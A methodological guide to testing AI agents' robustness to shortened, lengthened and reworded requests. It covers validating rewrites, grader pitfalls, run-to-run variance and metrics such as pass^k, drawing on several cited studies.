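Besides the rewrite that names Paris, the Eiffel Tower question has two other naturalistic rewrites. One asks about the "capital city where eiffel tower is", which is correct only because the tower is in the capital, and it gives the agent that fact. The other asks for the "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" and specifies the most recent census. It leaves all the reasoning to the agent and uses 12 words where the original used 25, so a model can cut a request by about half without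 changing the task.

Length also changed in all five examples, although none of the four levels is meant to vary it. The typed-in-a-hurry versions of the Eiffel Tower question have 12, 14 and 19 words, all shorter than the original, while both chatty versions of the flight request are longer than the original request. Five examples can't establish a pattern, but they show why a tester can't assume that changing a request's style leaves its length the same, or the reverse.

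### What a rewriter changes without instructions

Models asked to rewrite a message tend to clean it up as well. Zhou and colleagues wanted requests with realistic typing errors, but found that stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them, so the team switched to the older GPT-4o-mini. Cleanup is also a problem for a tester who shortens real users' messages. If the model fixes the spelling too, the shortened version may be easier to read than the original, and that gain could hide a drop in the agent's performance caused by the shortening.

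Model-written rewrites also remove ambiguities. Zhou and colleagues give "What is the date today?" as a paraphrase of "What day is it today?", but "Friday" answers only the original question.

Models also impose their own style, even when told to leave the style alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Asked to make only minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student wrote that the perks of these cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps".

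Essays leave more room for such drift than a 22-word request with fixed values, and the models had received an expert's comments on each draft, which may explain some of the changes. Still, Abdulhai and colleagues found the largest shifts in meaning when the models had to complete or expand an essay. If the same is true of requests, lengthened versions will contain more of the rewriter's own style and ideas than same-length paraphrases do, so they need the closest inspection.

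### The same-length paraphrase as a control

The model that writes the shorter and longer versions should also write the same-length paraphrase, which separates the effect of length from that of rewording. The prompt for the paraphrase is the shortening prompt with two changes. The target length becomes 90% to 110% of the original, and the instruction to remove words becomes one to change the wording and sentence order without adding or removing anything.

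Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the original requests, 74% of the same-length paraphrases and 72% of the shortened versions. Success falls by eight points from the originals to the shortened versions, but the paraphrase results suggest that six of those points come from rewriting and only two from length. This estimate assumes that the model's rewriting does equal damage at every length, which may be false, particularly for lengthened versions. It is still much better than attributing all eight points to length.

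Hristov shows that rewriting alone can make an agent less accurate. In his main experiment, he replaced an agent's earlier reasoning with a shorter version and let the agent continue the task. Agents given the shorter version usually reasoned more briefly afterwards, and they reached exactly the right answer in 166 of 174 runs, compared with 165 of 174 with the original reasoning. To test whether any rewording would have the same effect, he also tried paraphrases with 90% to 110% of the original word count. These barely changed the amount of later reasoning (the median rose by 0.7%), but the number of runs with exactly the right answer fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69.

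So rewriting the notes hurt these agents even though it didn't shorten them. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because they used different sets of runs and the shortened notes had first passed a review for accuracy. The notes are also full of interim figures and decisions, which may make them easier to damage than user requests. Hristov concludes that the loss leaves open how much length contributed. The scores can't show whether the paraphrases lost a fact or merely phrased it in a way the agents handled badly, so someone has to compare the texts to find out.

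## Checking that a rewrite still sets the same task

Even a careful prompt produces some bad rewrites, so before running an agent on a rewrite, the tester has to check that it preserves the task, meaning that the same outcomes count as success. The checks range from a few lines of code to a person doing the whole job. Each misses certain faults, and a check that works well on shortened requests may be nearly useless on lengthened ones.

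Four faulty versions of the Dana request show the difference:

- **Dropped ban (shortened):** "Move Thursday's 3 pm Dana call to Friday morning, 45 minutes."
- **Swapped days (shortened):** "Move Friday morning's Dana call to Thursday 3 pm, 45 minutes, notifying nobody else."
- **Added time (lengthened):** the 47-word version with "ideally at 10:30" inserted.
- **Added hint (lengthened):** the 47-word version with "using the calendar's update function" inserted.

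The table lists the checks from cheapest to dearest. Its entries follow from how each check works and are not measured rates.

| Check | Dropped ban | Swapped days | Added time | Added hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers and names | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Embedding similarity | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Entailment in both directions | Usually catches | May catch | Usually catches | Usually catches |
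| Model judge | Usually catches | Usually catches | Usually catches | Catches if asked about hints |
| Human review | Usually catches | Usually catches | Usually catches | Catches if asked about hints |
| Solving the task from the rewrite | May catch | Catches | Misses | Misses |

### Matching numbers and names

A program can extract every number, date, time and name from the original request and its rewrite, then compare the two lists. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with numbers in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, when they had a model paraphrase school maths problems. A paraphrase had to contain exactly the same numbers as the original, each appearing equally often, and the model kept trying until it produced one that did.

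Comparing the full lists of values finds both a shortened request that has lost "45 minutes" and a lengthened one that has gained "10:30". A search for missing values alone would not find the addition. Counting repeats also finds a longer version that emphasizes a deadline by stating it twice.

This check ignores how the values relate to each other. The version with swapped days contains all five strings the rewriter had to copy, but it specifies the opposite move. The check can also miss changes to prohibitions, which often contain no number or name. A tester can add a list of words and phrases that set limits, such as "not", "only", "before", "at least" and "unless", and flag any rewrite in which they change. Flagged rewrites should go to a reader rather than be rejected automatically, since a sound rewrite may word the same ban differently.

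### Why similarity scores are weak evidence

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. Testers compute a single score for how similar the lists for the original and the rewrite are, where a score near 1 means the texts are close. They usually accept rewrites above some threshold. Cao and colleagues used 0.7. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used 0.75 in *Say It Another Way*, a threshold they chose by comparing automatic filters with human judgments.

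Because the score summarises the whole text, it should barely move when a rewrite loses one "not" or changes one date, since the text is still about the same call, people and calendar. Lengthening makes this worse, because adding a greeting and a few connecting sentences is likely to lower the score more than adding the words "at 10:30". A tester who looks only at the lowest scores will therefore tend to find chatty rewrites that still set the same task.

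Chataigner and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. One rewrite changed "the family with young kids" to "the family for young kids". Their human annotators rejected it for changing the meaning, but it passed the 0.75 threshold. A formal rewrite of a passage about a job interview fell below the threshold, although the annotators had accepted it. It changed "interview" to "assessment" and "got every single question wrong" to "providing incorrect answers to every question".

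A high average score can hide rewrites that change the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts that tell a language model how to grade other models' answers. The prompts had an average similarity of 0.93. Three people also rated whether both prompts in each pair set the same grading task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are different, and Subasic and colleagues read 76 as a sign of high equivalence, so the gap between the numbers doesn't measure an error. But in one pair, the first prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and the second asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense technical answer could deserve a yes to the first and a no to the second.

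Subasic and colleagues also found that models did not grade more consistently when the prompts were more similar (the correlation was −0.11). But nearly all the similarity scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and a correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

A very low score is still useful. It can reveal that the rewriting model answered the request, refused it or wrote about something else.

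### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Fairly small models can estimate the probability of this for a pair of texts, and a tester can run such a model in both directions. The rewrite has probably added something if the original doesn't entail it, and has probably lost something if it doesn't entail the original. The tester should save both scores, because shortened versions are more likely to lose content and lengthened versions are more likely to add it.

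In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this check on paraphrases of factual questions and maths problems, and kept only the paraphrases that scored at least 0.75 in both directions.

Requests are harder to check than questions of fact because entailment models learn mostly from statements, and a request like "Move my call" is neither true nor false. Turning both texts into statements that begin "The user wants" should help. The model also has only the two texts, not the calendar, so it will reject a shortened version that omits "45 minutes" even though the agent can look up the duration. This is acceptable in the main comparison, where every version should keep such details anyway.

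### A model judge asked what was dropped and what was added

A large language model can compare two requests more flexibly. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the original and the paraphrase and asked it to answer yes or no: did they have the same intent and meaning, with no constraints added or removed? Because one answer covers omissions, additions, assumptions and tone, a "no" doesn't show which of them caused the paraphrase to fail.

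In a test of length, it makes more sense to ask separately what the rewrite dropped and what it added. One prompt can do both jobs:

> Below are two requests, A and B, written for an assistant. List everything in A that is missing from B, or that B makes weaker, stronger or vaguer. Include goals, names, dates, amounts, limits, prohibitions, preferences, reasons, steps and tool names. Ignore greetings, polite phrases and word order. For each item, quote the words from A. If there is nothing to list, reply only with NONE.
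>
> A: {first request}
>
> B: {second request}

When the original is A, the reply lists what the rewrite dropped, and when the texts are swapped, it lists what the rewrite added. The prompt doesn't reveal which request is the original. A program can confirm that each quotation occurs in A, and the tester can then look up each dropped item in the list of contents to see whether it was necessary, recoverable or redundant. Faghih and colleagues tested only the single question, so it is unclear how many more faults the two lists would find. But a person can check a list of quotations in seconds, which isn't possible with a bare "yes".

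The judge should be a different model from the rewriter. A model that treats "affordable" as equivalent to "lowest price" when it rewrites a request will probably do so again when it judges the result. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both steps, but later required a second model to agree as well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised agreement with human reviewers from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

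The second judge also affected the main results. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across all wordings. They report that their conclusions held under stricter filtering, and the rate hardly changed for weak models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, it went from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The falls were smaller with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, and having fewer wordings per question may account for part of them. Even so, faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the apparent instability in those two GPT-4.1 models. Faulty rewrites can cause a larger share of an agent's failures when the agent is more reliable, so tests of strong agents need the fewest faulty rewrites.

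### Human review

People can spot all four faults in the Dana examples, but how well they do depends on the question. Chataigner and colleagues had two people rate each of 4,452 paraphrases, with a third to break ties. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.92 for one set of changed prepositions to 0.16 for one set of synonyms. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, but some were about meaning. For example, only one of the two raters accepted changing "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work".

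Cao and colleagues' two annotators applied the narrower standard that the answer must stay the same, and they also had to reject any rewrite that changed an entity, a relationship or a limit of time or place. They agreed on at least 96.7% of the rewrites of every type. Agreement was high partly because nearly all the rewrites were sound, and two people who accept everything always agree.

The tester can solve this problem by planting faults. The tester deletes the ban from some rewrites, adds a time to others, mixes them in with the rest and counts how many the reviewers find. The same planted faults can test the model judge. If reviewers find 18 of 20 dropped bans but only 9 of 20 added preferences, the tester should not trust a review that finds no faults in the lengthened versions.

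A good question for reviewers comparing two agent requests is "Can you describe a result that would satisfy one of these requests but not the other?" Reviewers need to see the initial state to answer it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the agent could find a detail that a request leaves out. They also need a separate question about whether one request gives hints that the other doesn't, because a hint can make a task easier without changing which results satisfy it.

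People may follow two instructions differently even when they agree that the instructions are equivalent. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators confirmed that reworded guidelines set the same task, yet agreement between annotators fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

### Solving the task from the rewrite alone

The most expensive check is to have someone do the task from the rewrite alone, then grade the result with the original task's grader. The solver can be a person or a strong agent that is not under test.

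Liu and colleagues did this for their maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved each original, its paraphrase, and a version with one number changed. Across 11 languages and three sets of problems, its answers to the paraphrase and the original matched 87% to 100% of the time. With one number changed, they matched only 4% to 16% of the time. The changed numbers test the check itself, and the low match rate shows that it usually detects a changed task. It misses some changes because some edits happen to leave the answer the same. The same model also wrote the paraphrases. It solved each problem only once, so some mismatches may be due to chance.

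Maths problems suit this check because they have one right answer, but the Dana request has 12 acceptable final states, so a successful run shows only that the rewrite allows one of them. A cautious solver who never sees the ban may still decide not to bother Lee, so the faulty rewrite can pass. The version that adds "ideally at 10:30" also passes, because 10:30 was always acceptable, and the version with the tool name passes more easily than the original. Solving is useful for finding shortened requests that have lost something essential, but not much use for checking lengthened ones.

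An easier exercise works for both. Someone who hasn't read the original lists every condition that the result must meet, using only the rewrite. The tester compares this list with a list of the conditions in the original. "10:30" and the missing ban would each appear on only one list.

The solver should also attempt the original request. If it fails on both versions, the task may be too hard or the grader may be wrong, so the failure is not evidence that the rewrite changed the task.

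### Why published validity rates differ

Published figures for how often rewrites keep their meaning look inconsistent until one compares what the reviewers had in front of them.

| Study | Texts reviewed | Filtered first? | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 250 rewritten search questions | Yes, by similarity | Same factual answer | 94.67% kept it |
| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250 pairs of questions | Apparently, by model judge and entailment | Ask exactly the same thing | 92.4% to 98.0% agreement |
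| Chataigner and colleagues | 4,452 paraphrased descriptions of everyday scenes | No | Right kind of change, natural, same meaning | 33.4% to 92.1% valid, by type and rewriter |

Both sets of high figures are estimates for rewrites that had already passed a filter, so a tester who skips the filters shouldn't expect to match them.

Cao and colleagues' 94.67% also seems to cover only part of their sample. It equals 142 out of 150, and they reviewed 150 rewrites from one dataset and 100 from another. The 100 did slightly better, so the figure for all 250 would be about 96%. Rates for individual types of rewrite ran from 86.7% for typing errors to 100% for politeness. The rate for typing errors was low partly because annotators rejected any rewrite that altered more than two characters of a name. The style changes lengthened questions by about 5 to 14 tokens on average, and no type of rewrite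 was meant to shorten them. The study is therefore some evidence that modestly lengthening a short question preserves the task, but almost no evidence that cutting a request in half does.

In Faghih and colleagues' data, agreement was lowest for GSM8K and highest for TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that people are prone to answer falsely. A likely reason is that a maths problem contains several quantities and conditions, any of which a rewriter can get wrong, while a general-knowledge question often contains only one. Agent requests are more like the maths problems in this respect.

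The meaning-error rates from Chataigner and colleagues are the easiest to misread because they are shares of the rejected paraphrases, not of all paraphrases. They range from 0% to 53%, depending on the type of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. The 53% rate was for DeepSeek-V3.1's synonym substitutions, but reviewers rejected only 37.7% of those, so about 20% of all its synonym substitutions failed on meaning. As shares of all paraphrases, the error rates range from 0% to about 21%, and the highest rate was for GPT-4o's attempts to switch sentences between active and passive.

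Most of the other rejections were for reasons that don't affect how an agent is graded, such as an unnatural phrase or an extra synonym in a sentence where only the prepositions should have changed. Between 79% and 100% of these unfiltered paraphrases passed when judged on meaning alone, a range that includes the 84% and 90% that Mizrahi and colleagues accepted by hand.

None of these rates transfers directly to shortened and lengthened agent requests, but they suggest that a fault rate of 5% to 20% before filtering would be unsurprising and that a few percent may remain afterward.

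### How many rewrites to review, and what faults do to the score

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 rewrites and finds no faults. One test of function calling rests on exactly such a review. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of drawing 50 sound rewrites in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a reviewer checks 50 rewrites and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. If the reviewer finds one fault, the upper limit rises to 9.1%. Lowering the limit to 2% requires 149 rewrites with no faults, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

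These fault rates are large enough to affect the results. If an agent succeeds on a share s of sound requests and a share s′ of faulty ones, and a share f of the rewrites are faulty, then measured success falls by f × (s − s′) even if the agent is perfectly robust. For example, if an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time and 5% of the rewrites are unsolvable, the apparent loss is 0.05 × (80 − 0) = 4 points. If the fault rate is 5.8%, which can't be ruled out even when a review of 50 rewrites finds no faults, the loss is 4.6 points.

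Comparing rewrites with same-length paraphrases corrects for faulty rewrites only if both sets have the same fault rate. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of solvable tasks, if 7% of the shortened versions are unsolvable but only 2% of the paraphrases are, shortening will appear to lower success by 4 points even if length has no effect. Lengthened versions can produce the opposite error. If 10% of them contain a hint that raises success from 80% to 90%, the average rises by 1 point, which could hide a small real loss.

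Results from Faghih and colleagues show that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether faulty paraphrases or models' sensitivity to wording lowered the scores. On GSM8K, all 13 of their models had lower accuracy averaged across wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Human reviewers had disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If all of those paraphrases were unsolvable, a model with 94% accuracy would lose 7.1 points, which is more than any model lost. Faulty paraphrases probably account for less than that, because a paraphrase can change the problem slightly and still have the same answer. But the accuracy figures alone are not enough to work out how much of the drop comes from the models.

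### What the checks throw away

A stricter filter removes more faulty rewrites, but those left may no longer represent the ones the tester wanted to study. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 4.37, a loss of 48%. Reviewers had disputed only 7.6% of the pairs that the first judge accepted. If the reviewed pairs were typical, at least 40 of every 48 discarded paraphrases were sound. GPT-5 as the second judge removed only 14%.

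Dropping requests that have no acceptable rewrite skews a test of length, because the hardest requests to shorten are the dense ones, in which nearly every word sets a condition. If 60 of 100 requests have an acceptable shortened version, those 60 will mostly be the ones with the most padding, and an agent that handles them well may still struggle with a terse request for a complicated job. Loosening the filter won't fix this, since the other 40 may have no sound version at that length. The tester can instead compare all versions on the same 60 tasks, report how many requests were dropped, and check whether the agent does better on the originals of the 60 than on those of the 40.

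Some filters are wrong for this purpose. Faghih and colleagues remove paraphrases that are too close to the original. They divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and reject any paraphrase that scores 0.8 or above. A request shortened only by deleting words shares all its words with the original, so it would score 1.0 and be rejected however short it was.

Replacing a rejected rewrite with the original is also a mistake. Chataigner and colleagues did this when no paraphrase passed their filters. When GPT-4o changed inputs between active and passive voice, people accepted at least one of its rewrites for only 59.6% of inputs. If the filters had rejected the same rewrites, about 40% of the comparisons would have compared the original with itself, and a real loss of 10 points would have appeared as 6.

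The most serious form of selection is discarding rewrites because agents fail on them, which makes the test circular. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) discards reworded prompts that lead to contradictory rankings, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. That is reasonable when the goal is a stable ranking of models, but a robustness test that did the same might discard evidence of the sensitivity to wording it is meant to measure.

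Using the results to prove that the rewrites are sound is equally circular. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 265,000 paraphrased questions and left manual checks for later work. They argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning partly because models gave steadily more distinct answers to a question as paraphrases were added. But that number can't fall when another wording is added, so the trend is weak evidence. They also note that average accuracy was the same on the first and fifth paraphrases, but this would also happen if both were damaged to the same degree. Their prompt told the rewriting model to avoid negations, which is risky for questions that ask which option is *not* correct.

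Reading the failures after a run is still worthwhile, as long as the reviewer reads the successes in the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 rewritten tasks are unsolvable and the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest. It will fail about 24 tasks, 5 of them because of the rewrite. If the tester removes faulty rewrites only from among the failures, the agent's score can only go up. The reviewer should therefore get a mix of successes and failures without being told which are which.

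### A recommended sequence

Checks that take little effort should run on every rewrite, and each later step should focus on what the earlier ones leave unresolved. All the checking should be finished before any agent is tested.

1. A program compares the length, numbers, names and dates of each rewrite with the original. If a value is missing or new, the rewriting model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The program also flags changes in words such as "not", "only" and "before". Similarity scores serve only to catch output that is completely off the subject.
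2. A model from a different family lists what each rewrite dropped and what it added. An entailment model can provide a cheap second opinion. Disagreement between them sends the rewrite to a person and doesn't reject it automatically.
3. People read every flagged rewrite, and as many of the others as they can. For a benchmark of 200 tasks with three versions each, there are 600 pairs, which is ten hours of work at a minute per pair. In a larger benchmark, reviewers should read at least 149 unflagged rewrites of each version, because a clean sample of paraphrases says nothing about the shortened requests. Planted faults show how much a clean result is worth.
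4. A strong agent that is not part of the test attempts the originals and the shortened versions. Where it succeeds on the original and fails on the rewrite, a person compares the two texts. The rewrite goes only if the person finds a fault in it, since the strong agent may itself be bad at reading terse requests.
5. The tester freezes the accepted set and records how many rewrites each step removed, along with the average length of each version before and after filtering.

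If someone finds a faulty rewrite after the runs, the tester should check every other rewrite for the same kind of fault, including those on which the agent succeeded. The tester should then report the results both with and without the faulty rewrites.

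## Grading the runs and separating wording from chance

After freezing the rewrites, the tester runs the agent on every version and grades the results. A difference in grades between versions may still come from the grader or from chance.

### An answer key without "Miami, FL"

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested how well nine models turned a request into a correct tool call. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, and had Llama 3.1 70B reword each one. One of the two researchers read 50 of the rewordings and found no change in meaning. The grader compared the function's name and the values passed to it with an answer key, without running the calls.

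Every model did worse after rewording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest drop, from 91.5% to 84.5%, and Granite 3.1 8B had the largest, from 94.5% to 77%. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report the drops as percentages of the original score, so these two appear as 8% and 19% rather than 7 and 17.5 percentage points.

One row of their results contains a mistake. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they print a drop of 11%, but the scores beside it, 0.925 and 0.765, give 17%. All three of Haiku's scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's, and Haiku's other printed percentage doesn't match them either. Somebody may have copied the scores from the wrong row, in which case 11% could be correct. Either figure leaves the range of 8% to 19% unchanged.

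Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatches in the values passed to a function. For example, one request asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and its rewording changes this to "Miami,FL". Agents given the rewording passed "Miami, FL" to the weather function. The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the grader failed a correct call. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that the evaluation method caused most of the failures.

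That conclusion goes slightly beyond the count, because a genuinely wrong value is also a mismatch. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on the share of failures caused by the answer key. Even so, the answer key could account for nearly all of the added failures. Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones, an increase of 28. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatches, that is 25 to 31 failures.

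The same study also gave the agents extra tools related to the right one, without changing the requests. Accuracy fell by only 1% to 8%, but most of the errors were real, such as calling the wrong function. The smaller drop was therefore better evidence of a weakness in the agents.

A rewrite can keep a request's meaning but change names or values so that they no longer match the answer key. This is particularly likely in tests of length, since a model that shortens a request tends to write "FL", "Fri" or "45 min". Making the rewriter copy names and values exactly, as the prompts given earlier do, removes most of the risk. A tester who wants to include abbreviations because real users write them has to add them to the answer key first.

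Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest replacing exact matching with a measure of similar meaning, but this could accept "Miami, OK", which is a different town. It is safer to convert values to a standard form before comparing them. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service tasks translated from English into five other languages. Its software converts each value in a tool call to the standard English one before the tool runs, and converts the final data the same way before grading.

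### When rewording changes the form of the answer

Rewording can also change how a model presents an answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and ran them on five small models from 2025. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose, which an exact-match grader marks wrong even if it contains the correct answer. When Liu and Meng searched the full responses to these variants for the correct label, they found it in only about 22% of them. The type of task predicted the problem better than the model did.

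Attributing the 22% to rewording requires comparing it with the rate for the unchanged prompts. It also requires checking whether each variant still asked for a bare label, because prose is a reasonable reply if it didn't.

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, by Maiti and Chowdhury, separates the content of an answer from its format and includes a rerun baseline. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. For each item, they had to return the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases as JSON, a structured text format that tool calls often use. Each model ran three times on an original prompt and three times on each of three rewordings.

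Qwen2.5 7B produced usable JSON for 98.6% of the items with the original prompt, 97.9% with one rewording, and only 31% with each of the other two. Its categories still matched those from the original prompt 94% to 95% of the time. Chance can't explain the drop in usable JSON, because the model returned JSON in all three runs of the original prompt on 98.4% of the items. Four of the eight models followed the format almost equally well with every wording.

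The wording of the printed prompts may explain Qwen's failures. The original prompt and the rewording that worked for Qwen both call the key phrases a "list". The two rewordings that failed say only that the field must contain three phrases, and in the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote three phrases without the brackets that make a list in JSON. Every prompt required valid JSON, so the error was still Qwen's, but those two rewordings had removed a hint about the format. This explanation doesn't fit Llama 3 8B, which did well on one of the rewordings without "list" and badly on the one that kept it.

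Whether a change of format is a failure depends on the task. A malformed tool call does nothing, so an agent that writes one has failed. If the agent correctly moves the call with Dana but reports this in a paragraph instead of a sentence, the user still has what they asked for.

### Exact match, final states and model judges

The three common kinds of grader go wrong in different ways when only the wording changes.

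| Grader | What it compares | How a sound rewrite can cause a false failure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer or tool call with a key | The agent copies an abbreviation or answers in a sentence | Convert values to a standard form and list the alternatives |
| Final-state check | Databases, files and messages after the run | The agent picks a different acceptable outcome | Check conditions instead of one stored state |
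| Model judge | The result or transcript with a description of success | The judge reacts to the request's wording, or changes its verdict by chance | Give it the same conditions and prompt for every version |

Exact match suits short factual answers. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for assistants, uses it but allows some differences in formatting. For agents that change something, checking the final state is usually better, provided the check accepts every outcome that satisfies the request.

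An incomplete answer key does more harm to a rewording test than a wrong one. If the key gives the wrong refund for a task, the agent fails on both versions, which lowers both scores without creating a gap. If the key lists only some of the right answers, the wording can affect whether the agent gives one of the listed answers. This fits the results of Rabanser and colleagues, who removed the airline tasks with known errors from *τ-bench* and found that accuracy rose for every agent but robustness did not reliably improve.

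Model judges can grade results that are hard to check with code, but they add some noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with images, measured this noise by running its judge three times on the same saved runs. The success rates had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Repeating the whole process, including the agent's work, gave 1.21 and 0.70 points for agents built on the same two models. The paper calls both sources of variation small, and neither changed its rankings. But a judge that shifts the score by a point on identical transcripts complicates a test that looks for gaps of two or three points.

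The judge's instructions have to stay the same throughout. Subasic and colleagues print several versions of a prompt that asks a model to score an answer from 1 to 5. One version defines a 3 as conveying about half of the information, while two others define only 1 and 5 and leave the judge to decide what a 3 means. For a rewording test, the judge should get the final state and the list of conditions taken from the original request, but not the request the agent received, so that the length of that request can't bias the scoring.

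### How much results vary when the wording stays the same

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents. The researchers combined three models with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A gap of that size between one run with the original requests and one with shortened requests could therefore be due to chance rather than length. The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then led to different solutions.

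These were mid-sized open models, and some newer agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) repeated 50 computer tasks five times with OpenAI's Astra model. The agent got full credit in all five runs on 40 tasks, in four runs on four tasks, in one run on one task, and in no runs on five tasks. Two runs picked at random would therefore have different full-credit results on only about 4% of the tasks.

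An agent's results on hard professional tasks can still vary widely between runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 14 tasks in every run and another 33 in only one or two. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for the agents and tasks at hand rather than use a figure from another study.

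Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at zero, because the software that runs large models isn't fully repeatable. The change also altered what they were measuring, with one model's success rate falling from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 55% of the time at normal temperature answers it correctly every time at zero. If a rewrite lowers the 55% to 45%, the model gets the question wrong every time at zero, so a 10-point shift looks like a complete reversal.

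Testers often summarise repeated runs with pass^k, a measure from *τ-bench*. It estimates the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. With N tasks and m runs of each, and with cᵢ successes on task i,

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with four successes in five runs contributes C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4/10 to pass^3. The related pass@k is the probability of at least one success. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%.

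Nguyen and colleagues divide pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate to measure how reliably an agent solves the tasks it can solve. In the fully translated setting, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest success rate of their three agents but the lowest ratio.

Many rewording tests report the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every wording. This score should also be compared with pass^k. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on each task, whatever the wording. It will succeed on all three of three wordings 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Pass^3 on the original request alone is also 73%, so the 17-point drop comes from requiring three successes rather than from rewording.

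### Comparing rewordings with reruns

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products, such as software for managing customer contacts. About 6,000 runs covered different wordings of some 20 questions, and another 6,000 repeated 50 questions word for word as a baseline. The researchers compared two sets of recommendations by Jaccard similarity, the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either.

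Repeating the same question gave an average similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. Rewordings that kept the buyer's intent, such as "top" for "best", gave 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361). For lists of ten brands, that means about seven shared brands between reruns and four or five between rewordings. More than half of the gap between 0.288 and a perfect 1 appears even when the question is unchanged, so without the reruns a reader might have attributed the whole gap to wording.

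The remaining gap is large, but part of it may come from the questions, because the reruns and the rewordings used different sets. A tester can avoid this by rerunning the same requests that the rewriter changed. Jack and colleagues also report a similarity of 0.135 for rewordings that add a condition, such as asking about software for a start-up with under 50 people, but adding a condition changes the task.

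Two model judges extracted the brands from each answer, and their lists for the same answer overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67. Jack and colleagues counted a brand only if both judges found it. Disagreement between judges lowers the similarity of both reruns and rewordings, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The study also measures similarity between lists rather than success, and two quite different lists can both be good advice.

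For an agent with a grader, the tester can count flips instead. This takes two runs of the original and two of the shortened version. Let F₀ be the share of tasks on which the two original runs disagree, F₁ the share on which the two shortened runs disagree, and F₀₁ the share on which an original run and a shortened run disagree. If the agent's probability of success on a task is p with the original and q with the shortened version, then on average

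F₀₁ − (F₀ + F₁)/2 = mean of (p − q)².

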